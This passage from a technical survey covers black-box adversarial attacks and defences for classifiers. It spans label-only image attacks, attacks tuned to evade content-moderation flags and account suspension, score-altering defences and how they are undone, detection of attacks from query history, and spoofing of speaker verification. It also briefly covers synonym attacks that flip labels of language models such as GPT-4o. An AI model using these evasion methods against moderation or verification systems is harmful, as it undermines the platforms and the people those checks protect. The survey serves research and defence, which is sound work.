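If a service returns only the top few scores, the target label usually isn't among them, so the attacker has no target score to increase. Ilyas and colleagues avoid this problem with what they call a partial-information attack. To get a picture of skiers classified as "dog", for example, they start with a photograph of a dog, so that "dog" is already on the list, and alternate between two steps. One step moves the image as close to the skiers as it can go while "dog" stays on the list. The other uses NES to raise the score for "dog" so that the image can move closer again.

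The experiments covered three attacks on the network Inception v3, one each for full scores, partial scores and bare labels. The partial-score attack was tested in its hardest case, where the service returns only one label and its score. All three attacks used randomly chosen target labels and an L∞ limit of 0.05.

| What the service returns | Images tested | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
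| All scores | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

The attacks needed about four times as many queries with one score as with full scores, and more than fifty times as many with bare labels as with one score. One commercial image filter at the time charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $22 with full scores, $113 with one score and $6,500 with bare labels. These results are for three particular algorithms from 2018, and later label-only attacks need far fewer queries.

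The partial-information attack also worked on Google's Cloud Vision service, which returned a varying number of labels with confidence values that did not add up to 1. With a limit of 0.1, the service labelled the altered picture of the skiers "dog" with 91% confidence. Some services deliberately alter their scores as a defence, but this has its own problems.

### Turning labels back into a soft quantity

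A single label gives no direction, so label-only attacks combine many labels into a number that changes gradually.

Ilyas and colleagues query 50 copies of an image, each with slight random noise, and measure how often the classifier ranks the target label first. Suppose the strongest other label leads the target by m, and the noise shifts this lead by an amount spread evenly between −1 and 1. The share of copies with the target label is then (1 − m)/2, for m between −1 and 1. This share is linear in m, like the chance of success for the spammer who thought the threshold was uniform between 2 and 8, because noise in the image makes the chance of success change gradually even when the threshold is known, just as uncertainty about the threshold does.

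The share is much less precise than a score. At m = 0.3 the true share is 0.35, but the standard error with 50 copies is about 0.07, which corresponds to an error of 0.13 in m. Halving the error takes four times as many queries. At m = 1.2 no copy gets the target label, so the attacker learns only that the lead is large. The attack therefore starts from a photograph of the target and stays close to the boundary. Each gradient estimate uses 50 altered images with 50 noisy copies of each, or 2,500 queries, which explains most of the increase in the table.

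Cheng and co-authors' OPT attack uses distance instead. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, define its objective as

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λθ/‖θ‖ gets a wrong label.

The distance to the decision boundary in direction θ is how far the attacker must move from the original image before the label changes. A binary search measures this distance from labels alone, and it usually changes smoothly with θ. In the spam filter example, the message at (1.2, 2.1) scores 12 and has to drop to 5. Lowering only x₁ takes a distance of 7/3 ≈ 2.33, lowering only x₂ takes 1.75, and moving directly against the weights takes 1.4. An attacker who keeps turning θ towards shorter distances reaches the best direction without seeing a score.

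Measuring each distance takes ten or more queries, so a later version, Sign-OPT, uses a single query to check only whether the boundary is closer in a new direction. Suppose the spammer has measured a distance of 1.75 in the direction (0, −1) and wants to try (−0.1, −1). Moving 1.75 units in the new direction gives a score of 4.51 and the message gets through, so the boundary must be closer in that direction. Moving the same distance in the direction (0.1, −1) gives a score of 5.56 and the filter flags the message, so the boundary is farther away in that direction.

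### Following the boundary with HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. Their attack starts from an image that already gets a wrong label, such as the original mixed with a lot of random noise, and repeats four steps:

1. Search along the line back to the original image for a point just on the wrong-label side of the boundary.
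2. Query B points at a small distance δ from it, in random directions u.
3. Average the directions, counting u as positive if the label was wrong and negative if it was right.
4. Step in the averaged direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, then return to step 1.

The average in step 3 is

(1/B) Σ φ(x + δuᵢ) uᵢ, where φ is 1 for a wrong label and −1 for the right one.

This sum is nearly the same as the one in NES, but it uses the decision instead of the score. It works only near the boundary, because far from it every φ is the same and the average is just noise. Near the boundary, it approximates the boundary's normal, the direction in which s falls fastest. Moving in that direction and then back towards the original image gives a boundary point closer to it. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the method to classifiers that may give different answers for the same image.

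Chen and colleagues compared the attack with OPT and with the earlier Boundary Attack, which takes random steps along the boundary and discards those that cross it. These are the median L2 distances on 100 ImageNet photographs, when any wrong label counted:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
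| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

A distance of 2.30 corresponds to a typical change of about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255 for each colour value. Targeted attacks were much harder, with a median distance of 10.95 after 20,000 queries. When changes were measured by L∞ distance, the targeted attack reached a median of 0.091 after the same number of queries. That is nearly twice the limit Ilyas and colleagues set, and the network was different, but the attack used less than 1% of the queries their label-only attack needed.

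Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJump attack matched white-box attacks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 after 5,000 to 10,000 queries, when both sides were targeted. They say it also matches white-box attacks on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but that comparison is less fair because it sets untargeted HopSkipJump against targeted white-box attacks.

### How much a label loses near the boundary

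Ma and colleagues derive how accurate an estimate built from signs can be. If the attacker tests q random directions, all at right angles to one another, in an image with d values, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

√q · Γ(d/2) / ( Γ((d + 1)/2) · √π ),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large d this is close to √(2q/(πd)). With exact differences in place of signs, the cosine would be about √(q/d). The signs therefore lose about 20%, and testing 57% more directions makes up for it, as long as q is small compared with d. For 200 directions and a photograph with 150,528 values, the cosines are 0.029 and 0.036.

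Close to the boundary, a label is nearly as useful as an exact score for finding a direction, even though a label carries at most one bit. Most of the error comes from testing only 200 of the 150,528 directions. Scores are more useful when there are enough queries to test every direction, because they recover the gradient of a linear model exactly. The estimate from labels still has a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the gradient, and the attacker needs binary searches to improve it.

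Scores have a larger advantage away from the boundary, because an attacker can use them at any point, while a label-only attacker has to find the boundary first and return to it after every step. How many queries this adds depends on the attack. Measuring distances to the boundary takes about 7% of the queries in HopSkipJump and 98% in OPT.

The same searches work on a detector with a tuned cut-off τ. As with the spam filter, they find the boundary without revealing the value of τ. Attackers who see only labels usually need more queries than those who see scores, except when a standard pattern such as stripes works at the first attempt. If a detector returns scores as well as decisions, as in speaker verification, the attacker can also estimate τ.

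### Recent label-only attacks on images and text

Ma and colleagues add a substitute model. Its gradient gives the attacker a first guess at the best change of direction, and queries to the target then test the guess along with some random directions. Their simpler method, Prior-Sign-OPT, records only the sign for each direction and so gives the guess the same weight as the rest, which can make the combined estimate worse than the guess alone. For example, if the guess has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient, combining it with 199 random directions gives an expected cosine of only 0.036 by their formula. The best possible weighting would give about 0.106. Their second method, Prior-OPT, comes closer to this by using slightly more queries to measure how much the guess helps.

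Ma and colleagues report that their approach needs clearly fewer queries than 11 earlier methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Part of that reduction comes from the substitute model, which an attacker who can see scores could also use.

Text is harder to search because words can't change by small amounts. An attacker who sees scores can find the words that matter by replacing each one in turn and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. With labels alone, most single replacements don't change the output. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a point count for each word position in place of the missing scores. It replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes, restores some of the original words, and then keeps trying other synonyms at the positions that still differ. Whenever a new version gets a wrong label, the position it changed gains a point. The method is more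 likely to send the target model versions that change high-scoring positions and read well, and it discards most of the others without querying the model.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on six language models, including GPT-4o, and four datasets, and report better results than earlier label-only attacks on every measure. The counts are a cruder signal than confidence. A position can gain points because another word had already brought the text close to the boundary. The formula exponentiates the counts, so a five-point lead makes one position about 150 times as important as another, and early luck could steer the rest of the search.

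Both papers mainly compare their attacks with other label-only attacks, so their main comparisons don't measure the current gap between labels and scores. Older results for the Square Attack and HopSkipJump don't settle it either. Both attacks were tested on ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but with different images and different measures. Andriushchenko and colleagues counted the queries until a change of fixed size succeeded, while Chen and colleagues measured the size of the change after a fixed number of queries. A fair test would use the same images, limits on changes and queries, and substitute model, if there is one.

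### The cost of being flagged

A moderation system may suspend an account after a few forbidden uploads but tolerate thousands of harmless ones. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore count flagged queries separately and define the cost of an attack as

(total queries) × c₀ + (flagged queries) × c_flagged,

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag. In the label-only attacks they tested, at least half of all queries were flagged.

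A binary search is a poor choice when the attacker needs to avoid flags. Narrowing an interval of 10 units to 0.01 takes ten queries, and the system flags about five of them. The attacker can instead start on the unflagged side and move towards the original in steps of 0.01. This takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. As a compromise, the attacker can take coarse steps of about 0.32 until the first flag, then steps of 0.01 within the last interval. This takes at most about 64 queries, two of which are flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall with only one or two eggs to break.

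This favours attacks that measure distances. OPT uses nearly all its queries this way, so it can avoid most of its flags by searching in small steps. HopSkipJump mostly tests random points around the boundary, and about half of those are flagged whatever the attacker does. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore built stealthy versions of both attacks, and their stealthy HopSkipJump estimates gradients the way OPT does. The table shows the queries needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10 on ImageNet, where a query is flagged if it returns the original label. The last three columns give weighted totals, in which an unflagged query counts as 1 and a flagged query as 1, 1,000 or 10,000. The figures for the stealthy versions are calculated from the ratios that Debenedetti and colleagues report.

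| Attack | Flagged | Unflagged | Cost at 1 | Cost at 1,000 | Cost at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 953 | 799 | 1,752 | 0.95 million | 9.5 million |
| Sign-OPT | 1,528 | 1,345 | 2,873 | 1.5 million | 15.3 million |
| OPT | 4,975 | 4,756 | 9,731 | 5.0 million | 49.8 million |
| Stealthy HopSkipJump | 611 | 1.13 million | 1.13 million | 1.7 million | 7.2 million |
| Stealthy OPT | 686 | 1.67 million | 1.67 million | 2.4 million | 8.5 million |

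OPT is the worst of the three original attacks, but it beats the other two if it searches in small steps and a flagged query counts 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. At a ratio of 1,000, the original HopSkipJump still has the lowest weighted query total. Its stealthy version overtakes it at a ratio of about 3,300. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the ranking is uncertain.

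The choice between standard and stealthy attacks is easier for L∞ changes. The RayS attack considers only directions in which every colour value changes by the same amount, up or down, and improves them by flipping the signs in rectangular blocks. It needed 328 queries on ImageNet, 244 of them flagged. The stealthy version needed about 103 flagged queries and roughly 290 unflagged ones, so it is better for the attacker even if a flagged query counts only twice as much as an unflagged one. Debenedetti and colleagues also tried both versions on a commercial detector of sexual images. To reach a median change of 32/255, RayS needed 172 flagged queries and the stealthy version 79. If a platform restricted each account after seven violations, the attacker would need 25 accounts with RayS and 12 with the stealthy version.

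Attacks that use scores typically start from the forbidden image and lower its score step by step, so the system flags every query until the attack succeeds. Debenedetti and colleagues call these attacks "blatantly non-stealthy" for this reason, and doubt that a security system would return scores. But suspensions depend on the number of flags, not the share of queries flagged. The Square Attack on ResNet-50 succeeds on its eleventh query in the median case, after triggering only ten flags.

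Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that the stealthy attacks treat unflagged queries as free. A stealthy attack might make a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If a platform allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after ten violations, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts, while the unflagged ones fill the daily limit of more than 400. (A patient attacker could reuse the same accounts on later days, so this comparison assumes that the attacker is in a hurry.)

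Their own search depends on c, the cost of a flagged query divided by the cost of an unflagged one. It queries the point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the unflagged end of the interval to the flagged end. With c = 1 this is a binary search, and as c grows its steps get smaller. With c = 3 and an interval of 10 units, the first query is 2.5 units from the unflagged end. In their test with c = 1,000, a binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as their search.

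Salmani and colleagues also reduce the flags in HopSkipJump's gradient estimate, which Debenedetti and colleagues had thought hard to do. They deliberately overshoot, moving the centre of the random points away from the boundary and into the unflagged region. Fewer points are then flagged, and the estimate gives the flagged ones more weight. The attacker learns 2 bits per flagged query if half the points are flagged and 4.7 if only a tenth are, although the average over all queries falls to 0.47 bits. With both changes, Salmani and colleagues report improvements of up to 40% over earlier attacks in some settings, and better results than the stealthy attacks even when only flagged queries are counted. However, the attacker needs a fair idea of the penalty for a flag to choose the split and the overshoot, and platforms rarely publish the details.

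## Services that alter their scores but keep their decisions

A service can return misleading scores without changing any labels. An attacker who trusts those scores may do worse than one who sees only labels. The decision still changes at a margin of 0, but the attacker sees a false margin.

### Multiplying the logits by a random factor

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all the logits by a positive number m, which they draw afresh for every query. The highest logit stays the highest, so the label doesn't change. If one label was originally F₁/F₂ times as probable as another, it becomes (F₁/F₂)ᵐ times as probable. For the picture with logits of 9 for cat, 6 for dog and 5 for fox, the service might return any of these:

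| Factor m | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.6% | 16.4% | 10.0% | 1.5 |
| 1 (true scores) | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 3 |
| 2 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 6 |

This is a serious problem for attacks that keep a change only if it lowers the margin. Suppose m is uniform between 0.5 and 10. The cat picture has a true margin of 3, and m is 0.6 on that query, so the attacker sees a margin of 1.8. The next change lowers the true margin to 2, but the attacker sees an improvement only if the new m is below 0.9. The probability of that is about 4%, so the attacker almost always discards the change.

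Dashtbani and colleagues tested the defence on three networks for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, with 1,000 images from each dataset, an L∞ limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives attack success rates for ResNet-18, one of the CIFAR-10 networks. The SignHunter attack estimates only the signs of the gradient.

| Defence | Accuracy lost (points) | NES | Square Attack | SignHunter |
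|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise on the input | 3.4 | 88.4% | 79.0% | 60.3% |
| Noise on internal features | 0.6 | 84.9% | 70.9% | 45.1% |
| Noise on the logits | 0.4 | 87.4% | 66.2% | 43.1% |
| Random factor, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 79.4% | 59.9% | 18.8% |
| Random factor, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 73.0% | 43.1% | 17.9% |

Many of the remaining successes probably depended little on the scores. On ImageNet, with the wider range of factors, the Square Attack still fooled the classifier on 49% of images, and it needed only 14 queries on average when it succeeded. Its opening stripes don't depend on any reply, and the attacker can always tell when the label has changed.

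### Removing the random factor

Attackers who know about the defence can send each image several times and average the replies. When Dashtbani and colleagues added this to the Square Attack, its success rate on ResNet-18 rose from 36–40% with one query per image to 62–76% with 25, depending on the range of factors. They argue that a wider range forces the attacker to average more queries. Wider ranges did protect better up to 10 queries per image, but not consistently with 25 or more. This may be because the effect of averaging depends on the spread of the factor m relative to its mean, which is 52% for the range up to 10 and 58% for the range up to 1,000.

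An attacker who sees three or more scores may not need to average. The cat leads the dog by 3 and the fox by 4, and the random factor multiplies both leads, so their ratio is always 0.75. If a change to the picture cuts the lead over the dog to 2, the ratio falls to 0.5 for any m. The better of the two APGD implementations in *AttackBench* used a loss based on this kind of ratio. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the method and receives the scaled logits. Such an attacker could compute the ratio from a single query, but they report no test of this attack. Rounded probabilities would be harder to use, because large factors turn most of them into 0 or 1.

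### Misleading trends

An earlier defence, from *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022), uses a fixed rule instead of random numbers. It divides the margins into intervals of width 6 and reverses the trend within each one. As the true margin falls from 5 to 1, the margin shown rises from 1 to 5, so an attacker who is approaching the decision boundary seems to be moving away from it. The margin shown crosses zero only if the true one does.

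Altering a CIFAR-10 network's scores without changing its decisions raised its accuracy from 0.1% to 80.6% against the Square Attack with 2,500 queries and an L∞ limit of 8/255. Adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images, reached 67.4% and lowered accuracy on clean images by almost 8 points.

An attacker can counter this defense by searching in the opposite direction and keeping the changes that raise the margin shown. With 100 queries, this cut the defended accuracy from 81% to 57%. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a second version, in which the margin shown follows a wave around the true margin. Parts of the wave mislead attackers who try to lower the margin, and other parts mislead those who try to raise it. This version kept accuracy at 76% or more against the same attackers, also with 100 queries.

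Two later groups defeated the wave by changing direction whenever the search got stuck. Dashtbani and colleagues' version, the Pendulum attack, raised the Square Attack's success rate on ResNet-18 from 46% to 81%. Successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average, so a test limited to 100 queries could hardly have revealed the weakness.

### Dashed Line Defense

The other group, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, blame the smoothness of the wave, because an attacker can follow any smooth stretch once they know which way to go. Their defence jumps between two lines. If b is the start of the interval that contains the true margin s, W is the interval's width and h is a number between 0 and 1, the service shows one of

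**Upper line:** b + hW + (1 − h)(s − b)

**Lower line:** b + hW − h(s − b)

With their settings of W = 6 and h = 0.3, a true margin s between 0 and 6 appears as either 1.8 + 0.7s or 1.8 − 0.3s. The service switches between these two lines every 0.12 units of true margin. A margin of 4.1 falls on the upper line and appears as 4.67, while a margin of 4.0 falls on the lower line and appears as 0.60. An attacker who lowers the margin from 4.1 to 4.0 sees this large drop and keeps the change. Every true margin between 0 and 4.0 then appears larger than 0.60, so the attacker rejects any further progress that doesn't change the label.

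Fu and colleagues tested three ImageNet networks on 1,000 images that each classified correctly, using the Square Attack with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. They tried the standard attack and three variants. One reverses direction after 23 failures in a row, one accepts a worse image half the time, and one uses simulated annealing, which accepts worse images often at first and less often later. This is the accuracy that remained on WideResNet-50:

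| Attack | No defence | Noise on the input | Reversed trend | Wave | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reversing | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Half of worse images accepted | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

The new defence has the best worst case, at 60.9%. But the attack that produces it, simulated annealing, is so weak that it leaves even the undefended network at 58.1%. At its starting temperature of 25, it accepts a step that raises the margin by 5 about 82% of the time, so for much of the search it hardly uses the scores. Fu and colleagues call their worst case a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by switching, but that can hold only among the attacks and defences in their table.

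They also prove a limit on the standard attack against a version that picks the upper line at random with probability p. If the true margin starts at W or more and no step changes it by as much as e, the attack succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(W − e)/e⌋,

even with unlimited queries. For W = 6, e = 0.5 and p = 0.5, that is 0.05%. In the experiment, the attack beat the random version on 30% of the WideResNet-50 images. The proof's assumptions probably don't fit the Square Attack, which starts by changing the whole image at once.

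A more basic weakness is that anyone who knows W and h can undo the defence exactly, without extra queries. Within each interval, the upper line gives only values above b + hW and the lower line only values below it, so the attacker can tell which line a margin comes from, although Fu and colleagues say otherwise. For example, a margin of 0.60 is below 1.8, so it must come from the lower line, and the true margin is (1.8 − 0.60)/0.3 = 4.0. None of the four attacks tries this, so the results apply only to attackers who don't know W and h or don't use them.

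The two 2026 papers differ on randomness. Dashtbani and colleagues consider a fixed rule easier to exploit. Fu and colleagues prefer a fixed rule because an attacker who gets random replies can repeat a query until both possible values appear. With p = 0.5 this takes three queries on average, although their formula gives five. Both objections are reasonable, but neither paper tests the other's defence.

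### The limit set by the labels

A label-only attack receives the same replies with or without these defences, so it works equally well. Both 2026 papers say that their defences don't stop such attacks, and Dashtbani and colleagues add that label-only attacks need far more queries. Chen and colleagues go further and call them inefficient in the real world, but their own appendix gives a more mixed picture. They ran RamBoAttack, a label-only attack, on the undefended CIFAR-10 network with 2,500 queries per image. The table compares the accuracy that remained with the results of the Square Attack:

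| L2 limit | Square Attack, true scores | Square Attack, reversed trend | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.8% | 92.6% | 94.8% |
| 1.0 | 2.2% | 90.0% | 94.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 82.4% | 94.1% |
| 2.0 | 0.02% | 73.0% | 69.5% |
| 2.5 | 0.01% | 63.5% | 10.4% |

Up to a limit of 1.5, the label-only attack barely reduces accuracy, and Square Attack does better even with altered scores. At 2.5, an attacker who ignores the scores reduces accuracy to 10.4%, so the defence's 63.5% accuracy greatly overstates the protection.

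A larger query budget would probably move the crossover to smaller changes. HopSkipJump needed only two to four times as many queries to match white-box attacks on CIFAR-10. False scores can therefore increase the number of queries an attack needs, by forcing the attacker to search with labels, but they don't make the classifier itself more robust.

### What honest users lose

Many users need the scores to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the predictions with 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For ResNet-18, Dashtbani and colleagues measured an error of 2.7% without a defence, 4.0% with factors up to 10 and 4.5% with factors up to 1,000.

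The network also gets 4.5% of its labels wrong, so a service that reported 100% confidence in every label would have a calibration error of exactly 4.5%. Multiplying the logits by 500 on average brings the reported confidence close to 100%. With the wider range, users therefore learn little more from the probabilities than from the label. Returning only the labels would protect the service at least as well against an attacker who understands the defence, and wouldn't give users false confidence.

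Altering scores does the most harm to users who apply their own threshold. Suppose a developer sends every picture with less than 90% confidence to a human reviewer, and a picture has logits of 9, 8.5 and 5. Its unaltered confidence is 62%, so it should go to the reviewer. If the service multiplies the logits by a random factor between 0.5 and 10, its decision stays the same, but 59% of the time it shows at least 90% confidence and the picture skips review.

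Fixed rules can have a similar effect. With only two labels, margins of 4.1 and 4.0 both mean about 98% confidence, but the Dashed Line example changes those confidences to 99% and 65%. Fu and colleagues show that the margin never changes by more than W, but they don't report calibration error.

Chen and colleagues largely avoid this problem by adjusting the logits both to make the margin misleading and to keep the top probability close to a recalibrated confidence. Calibration error on CIFAR-10 fell from 3.5% to 2.5%, so false trends don't have to make confidence less accurate on average.

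### Adding noise to the input

A service can also add random noise to each image before classifying it. The scores then vary from query to query, but so do the labels of images near the decision boundary, including some honest users' images. In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests, the stronger of two noise levels lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on ResNet-18 and 2.1 points on ImageNet. Fu and colleagues found that added noise made WideResNet-50 misclassify 4.2% of the images it had classified correctly without it.

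Noise that sometimes changes the returned label can hinder label-only attacks, because a binary search for the boundary may get a wrong answer and continue in the wrong half. It is not a complete defence, since *PopSkipJump* adapts HopSkipJump to noisy classifiers. To fool such a classifier reliably, the attacker also has to move the image past the boundary, because an image exactly on it would still get the right label about half the time.

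Noise protects less well than false scores against attackers who average the results of repeated queries. With the weaker noise level, averaging 25 queries per image raised the Square Attack's success rate on ResNet-18 from 57% to 97%. The average over many queries approaches the score of a slightly smoothed version of the classifier, which still has a gradient that attackers can follow.

### Detecting an attack from its scores

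A service can also leave its replies unchanged and look for attacks in its query history. Earlier detectors such as Blacklight flag users who send many similar images, but this also catches harmless sequences such as stills from a security camera. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second test based on the scores. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier replies, so the scores tend to drift over time. Lee and colleagues expect no such drift in the scores of harmless similar images.

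The detector works in four steps:

1. Compare randomly chosen patches of each new image with patches from earlier queries, and group similar images into sequences.
2. Once a sequence has at least 15 images, take the label that the classifier gave the first one and list its score for every image in order.
3. Use the Ljung–Box test to check whether scores close together in the list are correlated.
4. Flag the sequence if the test's p-value is below 0.025.

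For n scores, the test computes

Q = n(n + 2) Σ ρₖ² / (n − k), summed over the chosen gaps k,

where ρₖ is the correlation between scores that are k queries apart. A large Q gives a small p-value. If harmless scores really are independent, the threshold of 0.025 flags about 2.5% of harmless sequences, and Lee and colleagues measured 2% when they set it.

They then tested the detector on sequences of 50 images. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 harmless ones, which were random photographs, noisy copies of one image, and successive camera stills. Blacklight, at its default settings, also caught every attack but flagged at least 96 of the 100 camera sequences. The result for stills is encouraging, but a scene that changes steadily, such as a car approaching the camera, could produce its own drift.

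A second experiment hid 50 attack queries among 7,000 harmless images. The detector's average true positive rate was 100% on both datasets, and its false positive rate was 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues define the false positive rate here as the share of flagged queries that are harmless, so 6% would mean about three false alarms for every 50 attack queries. Under the usual definition, the share of harmless queries that are flagged, it would mean 420 false alarms. It is unclear which definition applies, because they also define the true positive rate in terms of flagged queries, and two such shares would have to add up to 100%.

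Unlike false scores, the detector also works against attacks that use only labels, because it uses the service's internal scores rather than what the user sees. It caught at least 98% of the queries from two such attacks, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. But detection took about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, and the detector needs 15 queries before it tests anything. The Square Attack needs a median of 11 queries on an undefended ResNet-50, so it can succeed before the detector starts testing.

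Lee and colleagues also tried OARS, an attack that learns how much noise it must add to its queries to avoid looking repetitive. It never succeeded within 50,000 queries on 20 images from each dataset. That experiment covered only the similarity check, so it doesn't show how well the score test would work against an attacker who tried to hide the drift.

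## Speaker verification with visible scores and a hidden threshold

A speaker verification system checks whether a recording comes from the person the speaker claims to be. It compares the recording with a stored model of that person's voice, computes a similarity score s(x), and accepts the recording when s(x) ≥ τ. This reverses the attacker's direction, since the attack has to raise the score to at least τ. A higher τ lowers the false acceptance rate (the share of impostors who get in) and raises the false rejection rate (the share of genuine users turned away).

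Some services return the score along with the decision so that customers can set their own thresholds. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Microsoft and Amazon documentation that describes such scores. It adds that services often send scores in the background even when the user sees only "accept" or "reject". An attacker can then read the score but not the threshold.

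### What the two replies reveal

An attacker can estimate the gradient of the score with natural evolution strategies (NES), as in the attacks on image services, and use it to raise the score. Neither the score nor its gradient depends on τ, so an attacker who sees only the score rise from 0.20 to 0.60 cannot tell whether it has passed τ.

An attacker who sees only scores can't learn the threshold τ, however many queries they make, because systems with different thresholds, such as 0.5 and 0.7, can return the same score for every recording. Lowd and Meek's spammers saw only decisions, so they could locate the boundary but not learn the value of τ. An attacker who sees both scores and decisions can narrow down τ, as with OpenAI's content filter.

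### FAKEBOB

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, use both replies in an attack called FAKEBOB. The attacker starts with a recording x of some other speaker and alters it so that the system accepts it as the target, while people still hear the original speaker. The attacker minimises

f(x′) = max( τ − s(x′), −κ ), with no sample of the recording changed by more than ε.

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, here between −1 and 1. Carlini and Wagner's confidence parameter, κ, sets how far above τ the score must be before the objective stops improving. Each round takes one step of projected gradient descent, using 50 queries to estimate the gradient.

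The same attack works on open-set identification, where the system has several enrolled speakers and either names one or rejects the recording. The target's score must exceed both τ and every other speaker's score, so the attacker replaces τ in the formula with the highest of these values.

The attacker doesn't know τ, so Chen and colleagues estimate it first:

1. Submit a recording that the system rejects, and note its score.
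2. Set a candidate threshold a tenth higher than that score.
3. Raise the score with the usual attack, checking the decision after every step.
4. If the score reaches the candidate and the system still rejects the recording, raise the candidate by the same amount and continue.
5. When the system accepts the recording, stop and use its score as the estimate.

Suppose τ is 0.60 and the first recording scores 0.50, so the candidates are 0.55, 0.60 and so on. The attack raises the score to 0.53, 0.57 and 0.59, and the system rejects all three. The next step raises the score to 0.64, which the system accepts, so the estimate is 0.64.

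The estimate can't be too low, because the system accepts nothing that scores below τ. It can be too high by at most the last step, which is 0.05 here. Both bounds assume that the scores are exact and the threshold stays fixed. From the last two recordings, the attacker knows that τ is above 0.59 and no higher than 0.64. If the score changes smoothly between them, three more queries on mixtures of the two would narrow that range to less than 0.01.

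### How accurate the estimate was

Chen and colleagues checked the estimates on two open-source systems, an i-vector system and a GMM system, whose thresholds they could look up. Both use statistical models of a voice, but their scores are on different scales.

| i-vector: true τ | Estimate | GMM: true τ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 1.47 | 0.091 | 0.0936 |
| 1.57 | 1.60 | 0.094 | 0.0957 |
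| 1.62 | 1.64 | 0.106 | 0.1072 |
| 1.73 | 1.75 | 0.113 | 0.1141 |
| 1.84 | 1.87 | 0.119 | 0.1193 |

All ten estimates exceed the true value, by at most 3%. Chen and colleagues report time instead of query counts, with estimates taking 628 to 804 seconds for the i-vector system and 157 to 314 seconds for the GMM. If the estimation ran at the same speed as their attacks on these systems, it would have used about 1,200 to 1,500 queries for the i-vector system and 1,300 to 2,600 for the GMM.

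They then ran the attack with κ = 0 and ε = 0.002. The x-vector system in the table uses a neural network, and Talentedsoft is a commercial service whose internals they couldn't see.

| System | Success rate | Average queries per recording |
|---|---|---|
| i-vector | 99% | 4,200 |
| GMM | 99% | 1,950 |
| x-vector | 100% | 4,600 |
| Talentedsoft | 100% | At most 2,500 |

The attacks changed the speech only slightly. On the open-source systems, the added noise had less than a thousandth of the speech's power. Attacks were harder when the original speaker and the target were of different genders. On the i-vector system, these attacks took 6,750 queries, compared with 1,550 for speakers of the same gender.

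### What the estimate adds

Chen and colleagues argue that earlier gradient-based attacks can't be used directly on these systems because those attacks ignore the threshold. This is true of an attack that stops as soon as the target has the highest score of any speaker, but not of one that keeps raising the score until the budget runs out. If any recording within the budget is accepted, the highest-scoring one is too, by the same proof as for the spam filter with the direction reversed.

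In verification, the estimation run is already a successful attack, since it ends with a recording that the system accepts. The estimate is useful afterwards if the attacker wants to prepare more recordings without submitting each one for a decision, or to exceed τ by a chosen amount. It also helps in open-set identification, where the estimation run may get the recording accepted as the wrong person. Chen and colleagues didn't run FAKEBOB without the threshold estimate, so the 99% success rate doesn't show how much the estimate contributed.

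### The cost of a wrong estimate

Suppose again that τ is 0.60 and the attacker's estimate is 0.64. A new recording starts at a score of 0.20. Each round of 50 queries raises the score by 0.01 and changes the samples by a further 0.00005.

| Score at which the attack stops | Largest change to a sample | Queries | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.0018 | 1,800 | Rejected |
| 0.60 | 0.0020 | 2,000 | Accepted |
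| 0.64 | 0.0022 | 2,200 | Accepted |

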